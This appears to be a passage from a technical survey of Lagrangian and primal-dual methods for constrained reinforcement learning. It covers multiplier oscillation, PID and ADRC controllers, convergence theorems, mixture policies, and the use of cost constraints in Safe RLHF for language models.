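The two-action example shows where the swings come from. Suppose the agent adjusts the probability p directly and ignore the bounds on p and λ. The Lagrangian is 0.2 + 0.8p − λ(p − 0.3), so gradient steps change the two variables at the rates

dp/dt = 0.8 − λ and dλ/dt = p − 0.3.

Let x = p − 0.3 and y = λ − 0.8 be the distances from the optimum. Then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so the squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0. The pair (p, λ) therefore circles (0.3, 0.8) at a constant distance and never converges.

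If training starts at p = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the cost is above its limit, so λ rises and pushes p down. When p gets back to 0.3, λ has reached 0.9, which is still too high, so p keeps falling until it reaches 0.2. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons.

Steps of finite size make matters worse. If both variables take a step of size η at the same time,

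x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx,

then x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η², and the circle widens by √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, one trip round the circle takes about 63 steps and widens it by 37%. With η = 0.01 a trip takes about 628 steps and widens it by 3%. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ first and uses the new value in the policy step. In that order the loop neither widens nor shrinks.

The policy and the multiplier can have different step sizes, h and η respectively. A cycle then lasts about 2π/√(hη) steps, and an initial error of y in the multiplier causes a swing of y√(h/η) in p. Quadrupling η therefore halves both the length of the cycle and the swing in cost. A faster multiplier has a drawback with noisy data, which appears in the experiments below.

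The example has no damping because its Lagrangian is linear in p. Stooke and colleagues start from a more general analysis, which Platt and Barr published in 1988. For parameters θ, very small steps lead to

θ″ + Aθ′ + ηg∇g = 0,

where primes denote derivatives with respect to training time and A is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the Lagrangian. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. If the Lagrangian curves downward in every direction, A is positive definite and the oscillations die out. The entropy bonus mentioned in an earlier section supplies such curvature. A neural network's Lagrangian may curve upward in some directions, and there the friction is negative.

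### How a proportional term damps the cycle

The basic rule makes λ depend on the sum of all past violations. Control engineers call this integral control, and they have long known that it tends to oscillate. Their usual remedy is to let the control also respond to the current error. For the multiplier, this means

λ = I + K_P g,

where I is the accumulated violation and K_P is a gain that the designer chooses. In the example, the price then changes at the rate x + K_P dx/dt. Since dx/dt = −y,

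x″ + K_P x′ + x = 0.

This is a damped oscillator. Any positive K_P makes the cycle die out, and at K_P = 2 or more the policy returns to the limit without oscillating. With K_P = 0.1 each cycle is 27% smaller than the one before, and with K_P = 1 it is 97% smaller. The method also converges with finite steps as long as K_P lies between η and roughly 2/η. With η = 0.1 and K_P = 1, the distance from the optimum halves about every 15 steps.

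The effective multiplier I + K_P g has the same form as the augmented Lagrangian's, λ + 2βg, and the two match if K_P = 2β. Both methods also add the same curvature term to the friction matrix. Stooke and colleagues conclude that only the quadratic penalty adds it, but λ in their equations already includes the proportional part, so the term is inside A. For very small steps the two methods are identical. They differ in practice because an augmented Lagrangian can change the effective multiplier during a policy update, as the predicted cost changes, while the proportional term stays fixed until the next batch.

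### The PID Lagrangian method

Stooke and colleagues add a third component and obtain the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller that engineers use for thermostats and motors. After each batch, the algorithm computes

I ← max(0, I + g),
λ ← max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,prev)),

where J_c,prev is an earlier cost estimate. The three terms have different jobs:

- The integral term K_I I supplies the price once training settles. At the limit g is zero and the cost is steady, so the other two terms vanish and K_I I has to equal λ*. With K_P = K_D = 0, the method is the basic rule with step size K_I.
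- The proportional term K_P g reacts at once to a violation and damps the cycle. Below the limit it is negative and lowers the price.
- The derivative term raises the price whenever cost is increasing, even if the policy is still within its limit. It ignores decreases, so it never slows down a recovery.

In the two-action example, the derivative term slows the rise in cost but does not damp the cycle. If the agent starts at p = 0.3 with λ = 0.6 and K_P = 0, p first overshoots to 0.5 without the derivative term. With K_D = 3, it overshoots only to 0.4, but the later swings stay that size, so the proportional term is still needed to shrink them.

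Both added terms pass noise from the cost estimate directly into the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues trained on batches of 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes, so the noise was considerable. They smoothed both signals with moving averages and measured the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

The basic rule led to oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. Further experiments on four tasks varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1. Adding a proportional term reduced total violations over the whole of training on all four tasks for every K_I below 0.1. On the hardest goal task, it also allowed combinations of high reward and low violation that no setting of the basic rule achieved.

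A large K_I on its own also removed the oscillations, as the formula for the swing predicts, but the agent earned less reward. With K_I = 0.1, noise made the weight on cost jump between almost 0 and almost 1, so in many updates the agent learned little about its task. Combining a proportional term with K_I = 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. When Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 during training, the term also made the cost climb gradually to the new limit, which would give a human supervisor time to intervene. They tuned all the gains by hand. *CSPO* describes the extra hyperparameters as the drawback of the smoother behaviour.

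### Units, starting values and caps

Since λ* grows in proportion to the scale of the rewards, the starting value and all three gains have to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths,

n = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖,

so that reward and cost pull equally hard at λ = 1. At an optimum that exactly meets the limit, ∇J_r = λ*∇J_c, so n equals λ* and the rescaled multiplier should settle at 1, whatever the units. On a navigation task, multiplying rewards by 0.1 or 10 changed the course of training drastically without this correction and hardly at all with it. Noise lengthens the estimated gradients, so the ratio is only approximate in practice.

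The correction also makes 1 a natural starting value for λ, which designers otherwise have to guess. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives much the same warning about a multiplier that reacts too aggressively or too slowly.

The effect of the step size η can depend on the optimiser. OmniSafe's code passes the violation g to a standard optimiser instead of adding ηg to λ. If that optimiser is Adam, each step is divided by the recent size of the gradient. λ then moves by roughly η per update, and a violation of 50 raises it hardly faster than a violation of 5.

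Most implementations also cap λ, because an untrained policy can exceed the cost limit for a long time. Suppose the first 100 policies exceed the limit by 35 on average. With η = 0.01, λ rises to 35. If the agent then becomes so cautious that its cost is 10 below the limit, λ falls by only 0.1 per update and takes 350 updates to reach zero. A cap of 10 would shorten this to 100 updates. The cap must not be below λ*, and the bound from Slater's condition gives a safe value.

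In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use a capped multiplier after training. Their agent is a transformer that adapts to a new task from its interaction history, with its weights fixed. After each episode, they divide the violation by the largest budget in the environment's range and use the result to update λ. λ then makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. They set the cap separately for each environment, and the step size is the same fraction of the cap in all of them. The adjustment lowered the average cost per episode in all five test environments but lowered the final return in four.

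### A controller with a moving target

Early in training the cost is often far above the limit, and any controller that tries to close the gap at once will overshoot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, therefore replace the fixed limit with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and glides to d. If the cost is steady at first,

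r(t) = d + (J_c(0) − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With a limit of 25, an initial cost of 65 and c = 0.1, the target is 54 after ten updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. A policy with a cost of 50 at the tenth update counts as being below its target, so the method deliberately tolerates early violations.

The other ingredient is active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which lumps together everything that affects the cost apart from the multiplier, including noise and the agent's growing skill, and treats it as one disturbance f. The model is that cost accelerates by f and that the multiplier counteracts it. An observer with gain ω continually estimates f from the measured cost, and the multiplier cancels the estimate. (The paper's equation for the model has a plus sign in front of λ, so that a higher price would speed cost up, but its final update rule matches a minus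 sign.)

Writing e = J_c − r for the distance from the target, and k_p and k_d for two gains, the rule works out as

λ = (k_p + ωk_d) e + (k_d + ω) e′ + ωk_p ∫e dt − r″.

The first three terms are a proportional, a derivative and an integral term, so once the target has reached d, the controller is a PID controller whose three gains depend on k_p, k_d and ω. Zhang and colleagues correctly present PID as a special case of ADRC, but the algebra also shows that the novelty lies in the moving target and in how the algorithm chooses the gains.

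The algorithm chooses ω automatically, keeping it above a lower bound that guarantees stability in the model. The bound depends on how sharply the disturbance responds to cost, which the algorithm estimates from ratios of successive changes in the measured cost. When the cost barely changes between two updates, the denominator is near zero and noise can make the ratio enormous. The paper also proves that ADRC tracks disturbances with less error and less delay than integral control, but the theorem does not cover a comparison with a well-tuned PID controller.

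In the experiments, ADRC reduced the share of training during which the policy exceeded its limit. The table gives this share in percent for three base algorithms. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that enforces a trust region, and TD3 learns from stored data as well as new data.

| Base algorithm and task | Basic rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
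| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 22 points for PPO with ADRC, and the gain with TD3 was small. When Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target from the PPO version on RacecarGoal, the share of training with violations rose from 33% to 65%. When they removed the adaptive gain instead, it rose to 54%. Both versions still had fewer violations than PID, which had 79%, so each component seems to help.

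ADRC still needs tuning, however. On the same task, violations ranged from 20% with k_p = 0.01 to 70% with k_p = 1. Every setting beat the one PID controller in the comparison, but the choice of setting mattered more than the choice between PID and the basic rule.

### Computing the multiplier afresh for each batch

Yu and colleagues do without accumulated violations. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), adds curvature to the multiplier's objective, so that the solution changes smoothly instead of jumping between zero and the cap. For each batch of trajectories with discounted returns R and costs C, it chooses the λ between 0 and the cap that minimises

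τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_c) + λ²/(2b),

where τ and b are positive constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = b (J_c + m(λ) − d),

unless the result lies outside the allowed range. Here m(λ) is an average cost that gives more weight to trajectories with a high priced return R − λC. The algorithm finds the solution with a short numerical search and needs no step size for the multiplier.

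If all trajectories have the same cost, m equals J_c and the multiplier is b(2J_c − d). The multiplier then starts penalizing cost at half the limit. With the paper's setting of b = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the multiplier is zero up to a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit.

Without an integral term, the policy need not settle at the limit. In the two-action example, it settles where the formula gives λ = 0.8. At that value both actions have the same penalized return, so m = p and the condition is b(2p − 0.3) = 0.8. The agent chooses fast with probability 0.35 if b = 2 and 0.23 if b = 5. Only b = 2.67 gives the constrained optimum of 0.3. Yu and colleagues show that, in general, the method is exact if b = λ*/m(λ*), which a designer cannot calculate without knowing λ*. For other values of b, they bound the violation and the loss of reward.

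They also prove convergence for policies stored as tables and trained with an entropy bonus. The proof uses the product q of two sensitivities, the most that the policy can change per unit change in λ and the most that λ can change per unit change in the policy. If q is below 1, the policy and λ change less with each round of updates and converge. A smaller b reduces q but loosens the bound on violations, which is proportional to 1/b. The condition on q is hard to meet because the bound on the policy's sensitivity grows as the least likely starting state becomes rarer, and with 1,000 possible starting states, the least likely has a probability of at most 0.001.

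This theory does not cover the neural-network experiments. On a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, PPO with SDLA exceeded the limit in 6.7% of updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian, and earned almost the same reward. SDLA's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update, so the cost can be steady even when the multiplier is not. A version that also began penalizing at half the limit, but did not adapt to the current cost, exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, so starting the penalty early explains only part of the improvement.

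Yu and colleagues also tested SDLA on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks with three difficulty levels each, in which the agent sees only first-person images. In all 18 settings, SDLA stayed within the limit on average and earned the most reward of the methods that did. The PID version of PPO exceeded the limit in nine settings, but never by more than 5%. SDLA's average reward was higher than that of human players in six settings and lower in the other twelve. The human figures come from ten episodes each.

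Some of SDLA's lead on HASARD must have a different source. On the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, it earned a reward of 19.5, while PPO without a cost limit earned 9.7. A cost limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained agent had clearly not learned the task as well. The baseline results came from archived runs, and differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

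### Gradient and PID updates on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of update rules so far, in a version of their study dated March 2026. They used four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit. On each task, they first trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers. Then, at each of two cost limits, they trained it with the best fixed multiplier, the basic update rule and a PID rule. With ten random seeds per setting, they did 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

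No rule won throughout. The table counts the tasks on which the average cost at the end of training met the limit.

| Tasks and cost limit | Best fixed λ | Basic rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, limit 10 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Navigation, limit 25 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Speed, limit 25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Speed, limit 400 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Among methods that met the cost limit, the basic rule earned the most reward in seven of the 16 combinations, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, the PointGoal task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit on average. The fixed multiplier and the basic rule exceeded it by about 2%, which is within the noise, and PID exceeded it by 23%, with an average cost of 30.8.

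The study tested only one PID setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, which Spoor and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This limitation is serious because the setting makes the PID rule in effect a slow version of the basic rule. With this K_P, a violation of 20 raises the multiplier by 0.002, which is negligible when a typical value is around 1. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which are at least 250 times larger even after adjusting for their division of costs by ten.

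A slow multiplier would explain PID's worst result, a cost of 27.5 on PointGoal with a limit of 10, which was not far below its cost with a limit of 25. The comparison also averages over only the last 5% of training, while a PID controller is mainly meant to reduce violations earlier. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the proportional term helps.

Plotting reward against cost for all 25 runs with fixed multipliers gives an estimate of the curve whose slope is λ*. On a circling task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On a button-pressing task, the slope hardly changes. λ* may therefore be very different at a cost limit other than the one a rule was tuned for, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits.

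For a hopping robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300 and then steep again. The true frontier over all randomised policies is concave, so it cannot have this shape. The trained policies must have earned less than the best achievable reward at some costs, whether because of the network, the training or noise.

Averages also hide large differences between seeds. On PointButton with a limit of 25, PID had an average cost of 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so several of its runs probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

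### The multiplier in language-model training

Developers also use these methods to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use PPO to train the language model to score highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and treats harm as a constrained cost.

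Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful responses tend to get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. This change matters more than it would in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative, because very safe responses can offset a dangerous one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

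Dai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues report that the adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than fixed weights did.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses the same PPO-Lagrangian loss, with its division by 1 + λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that also process images, spells out the multiplier update:

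ln λ ← ln λ + ηλg,

with g estimated from a moving average of the cost model's output. This is a gradient step on ln λ instead of λ. It keeps the multiplier positive without a floor at zero, but λ itself then changes by about ηλ²g, so the effective step size depends strongly on the current value. If ηg stays at 0.01, λ needs about 900 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1 but only about 90 to rise from 1 to 10. A small starting value therefore delays the response to harmful output, and a lasting violation makes the multiplier grow explosively. The moving average reduces noise but adds a further delay.

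*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier between zero and a cap, and takes one PPO step on the reward adjusted by the multiplier after each multiplier update. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost only when the model generates text.

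*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) warns that the usual alternating updates can also be unstable in LLM alignment, and adds a correction to both the policy and the multiplier steps to damp the oscillation. Companies deploy the final model, so users don't benefit if harmful and overcautious versions balance out during training.

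## Convergence of the average policy

Theorems about primal-dual methods use the word "converge" for three different results:

- The policy and the multiplier approach a stationary point, where neither would move further. For a neural network this may be a poor local optimum.
- The reward and cost, averaged over all the policies that training produces, approach those of the constrained optimum.
- The last iterate, the single policy that training ends with, approaches the constrained optimum.

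A designer who deploys a single network needs the last of these, which the next section covers. The older theorems prove one of the other two.

### Different speeds for critic, policy and multiplier

The classic argument relies on each part of the algorithm learning at a different speed. Borkar used it in 2005 for an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy together with a critic that estimates returns. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) applied it to deep reinforcement learning. RCPO trains its critic on the reward r − λc. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest.

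Let α_k, h_k and η_k be the step sizes of the critic, the policy and the multiplier in round k. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states the usual conditions in full:

Σ α_k = Σ h_k = Σ η_k = ∞,
Σ (α_k² + h_k² + η_k²) < ∞,
h_k/α_k → 0 and η_k/h_k → 0.

The infinite sums let each quantity travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise bounded. Because the ratios go to zero, each part eventually sees the slower ones as standing still. The proof then has three steps:

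1. The policy and λ look fixed to the critic, so its estimates converge to the correct values for them.
2. The policy has an accurate critic and a fixed λ, so it climbs to a local maximum of the Lagrangian.
3. The multiplier always faces a policy that has finished adapting, so λ rises if that policy exceeds the limit and falls if it is below.

Step sizes of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and 1/k meet the conditions, but the timescales separate slowly. After a million rounds, the multiplier's step size is only 16 times smaller than the policy's. By then the multiplier also changes slowly. A constant violation of 1 would raise it by about 14 over the first million rounds but by only 0.7 over the second million.

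Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of J_c meets the cost limit, and use this to show that the policy the algorithm converges to also meets it. If the policy stayed above the limit, λ would grow without bound, the policy steps would reduce almost nothing but cost, and the policy would end at a local minimum of J_c, which meets the limit by assumption. The assumption excludes cases like the earlier robot that got stuck above its limit while steering past an obstacle. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption, the algorithm may converge to a policy that breaks the limit.

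RCPO also handles constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. It then trains the critic on discounted torque and updates the multiplier using the measured average. This approach requires every local minimum of the discounted cost to satisfy the original constraint.

Under these assumptions, the policy converges with probability one to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint. The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no error bound after a finite number of rounds. It also does not rule out a fixed point with much lower reward than the constrained optimum.

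The standard two-timescale theorem does not cover the two-action example. It requires the fast variable's equilibrium to change continuously with the slow variable, but here the best response jumps from always choosing the fast action to always choosing the slow one at λ = 0.8. Updating the multiplier more slowly widens the swings in p.

In the paper's robot experiments, the learning rates were 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00015 for the critic, so the critic's was not the largest. The multiplier's learning rate fell by at most 0.1% over a million samples. With average torque limited to 25%, RCPO met the limit on three of six robots and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. On Ant, the torque ended at 15.2%, although an unconstrained agent used 36.7%. Either λ was still falling when training stopped, or the policy was stuck in a local optimum.

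Researchers still use the three timescales. *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025) applies them to a classic control problem, and *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) analyzes finite training runs with linear critics.

### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a rate of convergence to the global optimum. Their method, NPG-PD, updates the policy and the multiplier together in every iteration:

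π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) × exp( h (A_r(s, a) − λ_t A_c(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ),
λ_{t+1} = λ_t + ηg_t, cut off at 0 and at 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

Here g_t is the violation of π_t, and ξ is the safety margin in Slater's condition. The policy update is a natural gradient step, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix H. If the policy is a softmax with a separate parameter for each state and action, the inverse cancels the visit frequencies and leaves only the advantages, so the algorithm does not need to compute H or its inverse. The updated policy has the same form as the ideal policy in FOCOPS, with temperature τ = (1 − γ)/h.

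The theorem assumes that

- there are finitely many states and actions, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step,
- some policy meets the limit with margin ξ, and the designer knows ξ,
- the policy is a table of softmax parameters, and
- the algorithm knows every advantage and every J_c(π_t) exactly.

*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*, an extended version of the paper, sets h = 2 log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and η = 2(1 − γ)/√T. After T iterations,

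average of J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t) ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T),
average of g_t ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but both are very conservative for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, and the reward bound falls below 100 only after 490,000 iterations. Guaranteeing an average gap of 1 takes 4.9 billion.

For ordinary policy gradients on a table of action probabilities, the extended version proves only a rate of T^(−1/4), with a factor that grows with the numbers of states and actions. This result requires training to start from a policy that earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum.

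### Why the averages converge

The proof treats training as a repeated game between the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. The size of any constraint violation is at most B = 1/(1 − γ).

The policy's side comes first. Whenever π* would do better than π_t at the current price, the update moves π_t towards π*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, apart from a small correction. The initial policy chooses all actions equally often, so its divergence from π* is at most log|A|, and the policy cannot go on approaching π* indefinitely. Adding up all iterations gives

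average of [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t) + λ_t g_t ] ≤ log|A|/(hT) + B²/T + 2ηB³.

The last term appears because the price changes by up to ηB between iterations. Call the right-hand side E.

Squaring the multiplier update, as in the section on duality, shows that the average of λ_t g_t is at least −ηB²/2, so the average reward gap is at most E + ηB²/2.

For the violation, the same algebra compares the changing price with any fixed price λ in the allowed interval:

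average of (λ − λ_t) g_t ≤ λ²/(2ηT) + ηB²/2.

Adding this to the first inequality gives

average of [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t) ] + λ × average of g_t ≤ E + λ²/(2ηT) + ηB²/2.

Set λ to the cap, and consider the policy whose occupancy measure is the average of all the iterates' measures. If this policy breaks the limit, the left-hand side is its shortfall from the best score under an exact penalty with κ equal to the cap. An earlier section showed that the violation is then at most the shortfall divided by κ − λ*. Since the cap is at least twice λ*, κ − λ* is at least half the cap, so the violation is at most twice the shortfall divided by the cap.

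The step size η appears in the numerator of some terms and the denominator of another. Setting η proportional to 1/√T balances these terms and gives the rate.

### What sampling and function approximation add

In practice the algorithm has to estimate advantages and costs from samples. The sampled version of NPG-PD ends each trajectory with probability 1 − γ at every step and adds up the undiscounted rewards, which gives an unbiased estimate of the discounted return. Reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² iterations with 1/ε² trajectories each, or 1/ε⁴ trajectories in total, so halving ε requires 16 times as many trajectories. The 2020 analysis gave a bound of about 1/ε⁶ trajectories.

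With a neural network, the algorithm finds its natural gradient direction by regression: it looks for the vector w for which w·∇ log π(a|s) best predicts the advantages. More data reduces the sampling error in w. But even the best w for the states that π_t visits may predict badly in the states that π* visits, and more iterations do not remove this transfer error. For general smooth policies, it adds up to

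(1 + 2/ξ) √ε_bias / (1 − γ)²

to the bound on the reward gap, where ε_bias is the mean squared prediction error. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 5, a typical prediction error of 0.001 already adds 14, on a scale where the largest possible return is 100.

Without the natural gradient, the known rates are slower. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) uses ordinary policy gradients with long-run average rewards and costs. Both the average reward gap and the average violation shrink as T^(−1/5), up to an approximation error, where T is the number of environment steps. Halving the T^(−1/5) term takes 32 times as many steps. A smaller step size for the multiplier lowers the reward gap but raises the violation.

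### An average that no iterate matches

Suppose NPG-PD runs on the two-action example for T = 10,000 iterations, starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, with step sizes h = 1.39 and η = 0.02. Each iteration adds h(0.8 − λ) to the policy parameter θ.

At first the multiplier λ is low and p rises to almost 1. λ then climbs by 0.014 per iteration. When it passes 0.8, θ starts to fall, but θ has grown so large that p stays near 1 until λ reaches about 1.6. Then p drops to almost 0 within a few iterations, and λ falls by 0.006 per iteration until the cycle starts again. In each cycle, the agent almost always chooses fast for about 115 iterations, then almost always chooses slow for about 270.

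Cost averages about 0.3 and reward about 0.44, consistent with the theorem. But p is between 0.1 and 0.9 in only about 2% of iterations, and the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops.

The low-cost policies cancel the violations of the high-cost ones. If we average max(0, g_t) instead of g_t, so that nothing cancels, the violation is about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The theorem does not bound this average.

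### Mixture policies

An agent can run a mixture policy, which draws one of the stored iterates at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected reward and cost are exactly the averages over the iterates. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), among other papers, gives guarantees for a mixture policy. In the two-action example, the mixture chooses fast in about 30% of episodes, as the optimal policy does.

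The agent has to draw a new iterate for every episode. If a company draws one iterate and installs it in a robot permanently, the expected cost before the draw is still 0.3, but there is a 30% chance that the robot always chooses fast.

Averaging the weights of thousands of networks into one network takes less memory than storing them all, but the resulting policy can perform poorly. In the run above, θ swings between about 32 and −74, with a time average of about −28. The policy with this average θ almost never chooses fast and earns 0.2.

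Averaging the action probabilities works in a one-step problem but not in general. In the first section's two-decision example, taking the risky option both times has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. Suppose one policy takes the risky option with probability 0.9 at the first decision and 0.3 at the second, and the other policy does the reverse. Each has an expected cost of 0.27, but averaging their probabilities gives 0.6 at each decision and an expected cost of 0.36, which exceeds the limit.

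| How to combine the two policies | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Average the parameters | 0.44 |
| Average the action probabilities equally | 0.36 |
| Average them in proportion to visits | 0.27 |
| Draw one policy per episode | 0.27 |

Weighting by visits matters because the first policy reaches the state "risky so far" three times as often as the second. Its probability of 0.3 there therefore counts three times as much as the second policy's 0.9. The weighted average is 0.45, and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Weighting by visits gives the single policy that the averaged occupancy measure defines. To compute it, the algorithm needs the visit frequencies of every iterate, which are unavailable in a large problem.

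### Tightening the limit

The bound on NPG-PD's average violation is positive for any finite T. Training with a stricter limit d − δ can fix this. If the average violation of the stricter limit is at most δ, the average violation of the original limit is zero. The extended version of the NPG-PD paper shows that a δ of order ε is enough after about 1/ε² iterations, and that the average reward gap stays of order ε.

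The loss of reward is easy to bound. Let π̄ be the safe policy with margin ξ. Following π̄ in a fraction δ/ξ of episodes and π* in the rest lowers the cost by at least δ, so the best reward falls by at most

(δ/ξ) × (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)).

In the example, tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.27 reduces the best reward by 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2023) extends the idea to general policies with about 1/ε⁴ trajectories. It gives the loss from tightening as δ/ξ plus an approximation error, but omits the range of the returns, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). On a random problem with ten states and five actions, tightening the limit by 0.5 eliminated the average violation within 7,000 iterations, and the reward converged about as well as without tightening.

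"Zero violation" here still refers to the average over iterates. In the two-action example with a limit of 0.27, NPG-PD would choose the fast action almost always in about 27% of iterations.

Ruling out even a small average violation also takes more data. Suppose episodes last H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Tightening the constraint by δ can reduce reward by up to δH/ξ, so keeping this loss below ε requires δ to be at most εξ/H. The algorithm must then measure cost to within εξ/H instead of ε, which takes (H/ξ)² times as many samples.

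The published bounds differ by this same factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives a bound of about SAH³/ε² samples if a violation of ε is acceptable, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is no more than an unconstrained problem needs. If no violation is allowed, the bound is about SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), which is 100 times as large when the margin ξ is a tenth of H.

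No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ξ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves matching upper and lower bounds of about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ξ²ε²) samples for discounted problems. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by εξ/32, and its sample count also grows as 1/(ε²ξ²). When there are several limits, tightening all of them may leave no acceptable policy, so *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) first works out how much margin is available.

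### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Much of the cycling comes from the multiplier's memory of past violations. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, do without a multiplier. In each iteration, constraint-rectified policy optimization estimates the cost and compares it with the limit plus a tolerance:

- If the estimate is at most d + tolerance, the algorithm stores the policy as a candidate and takes a step to increase reward.
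- Otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost. If the policy breaks several limits, it may pick any one of them.

The algorithm returns one of the candidate policies at random. It can use any policy optimiser for its steps, and the initial policy need not satisfy the constraint.

With a softmax table, natural gradient steps and a tolerance of order √(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T), the returned policy's expected reward gap and expected violation are both of the same order. The proof again uses the fact that the policy can get closer to π* only by a limited total amount. Each cost step starts from a policy whose cost exceeds that of π* by more than the tolerance, apart from estimation error, so it brings the policy closer to π*. If most steps are cost steps, the reward steps must on average have moved the policy away from π*, which happens only if the candidates' average reward is higher than that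 of π*. Otherwise there are many candidates, and their average reward is close to the optimum.

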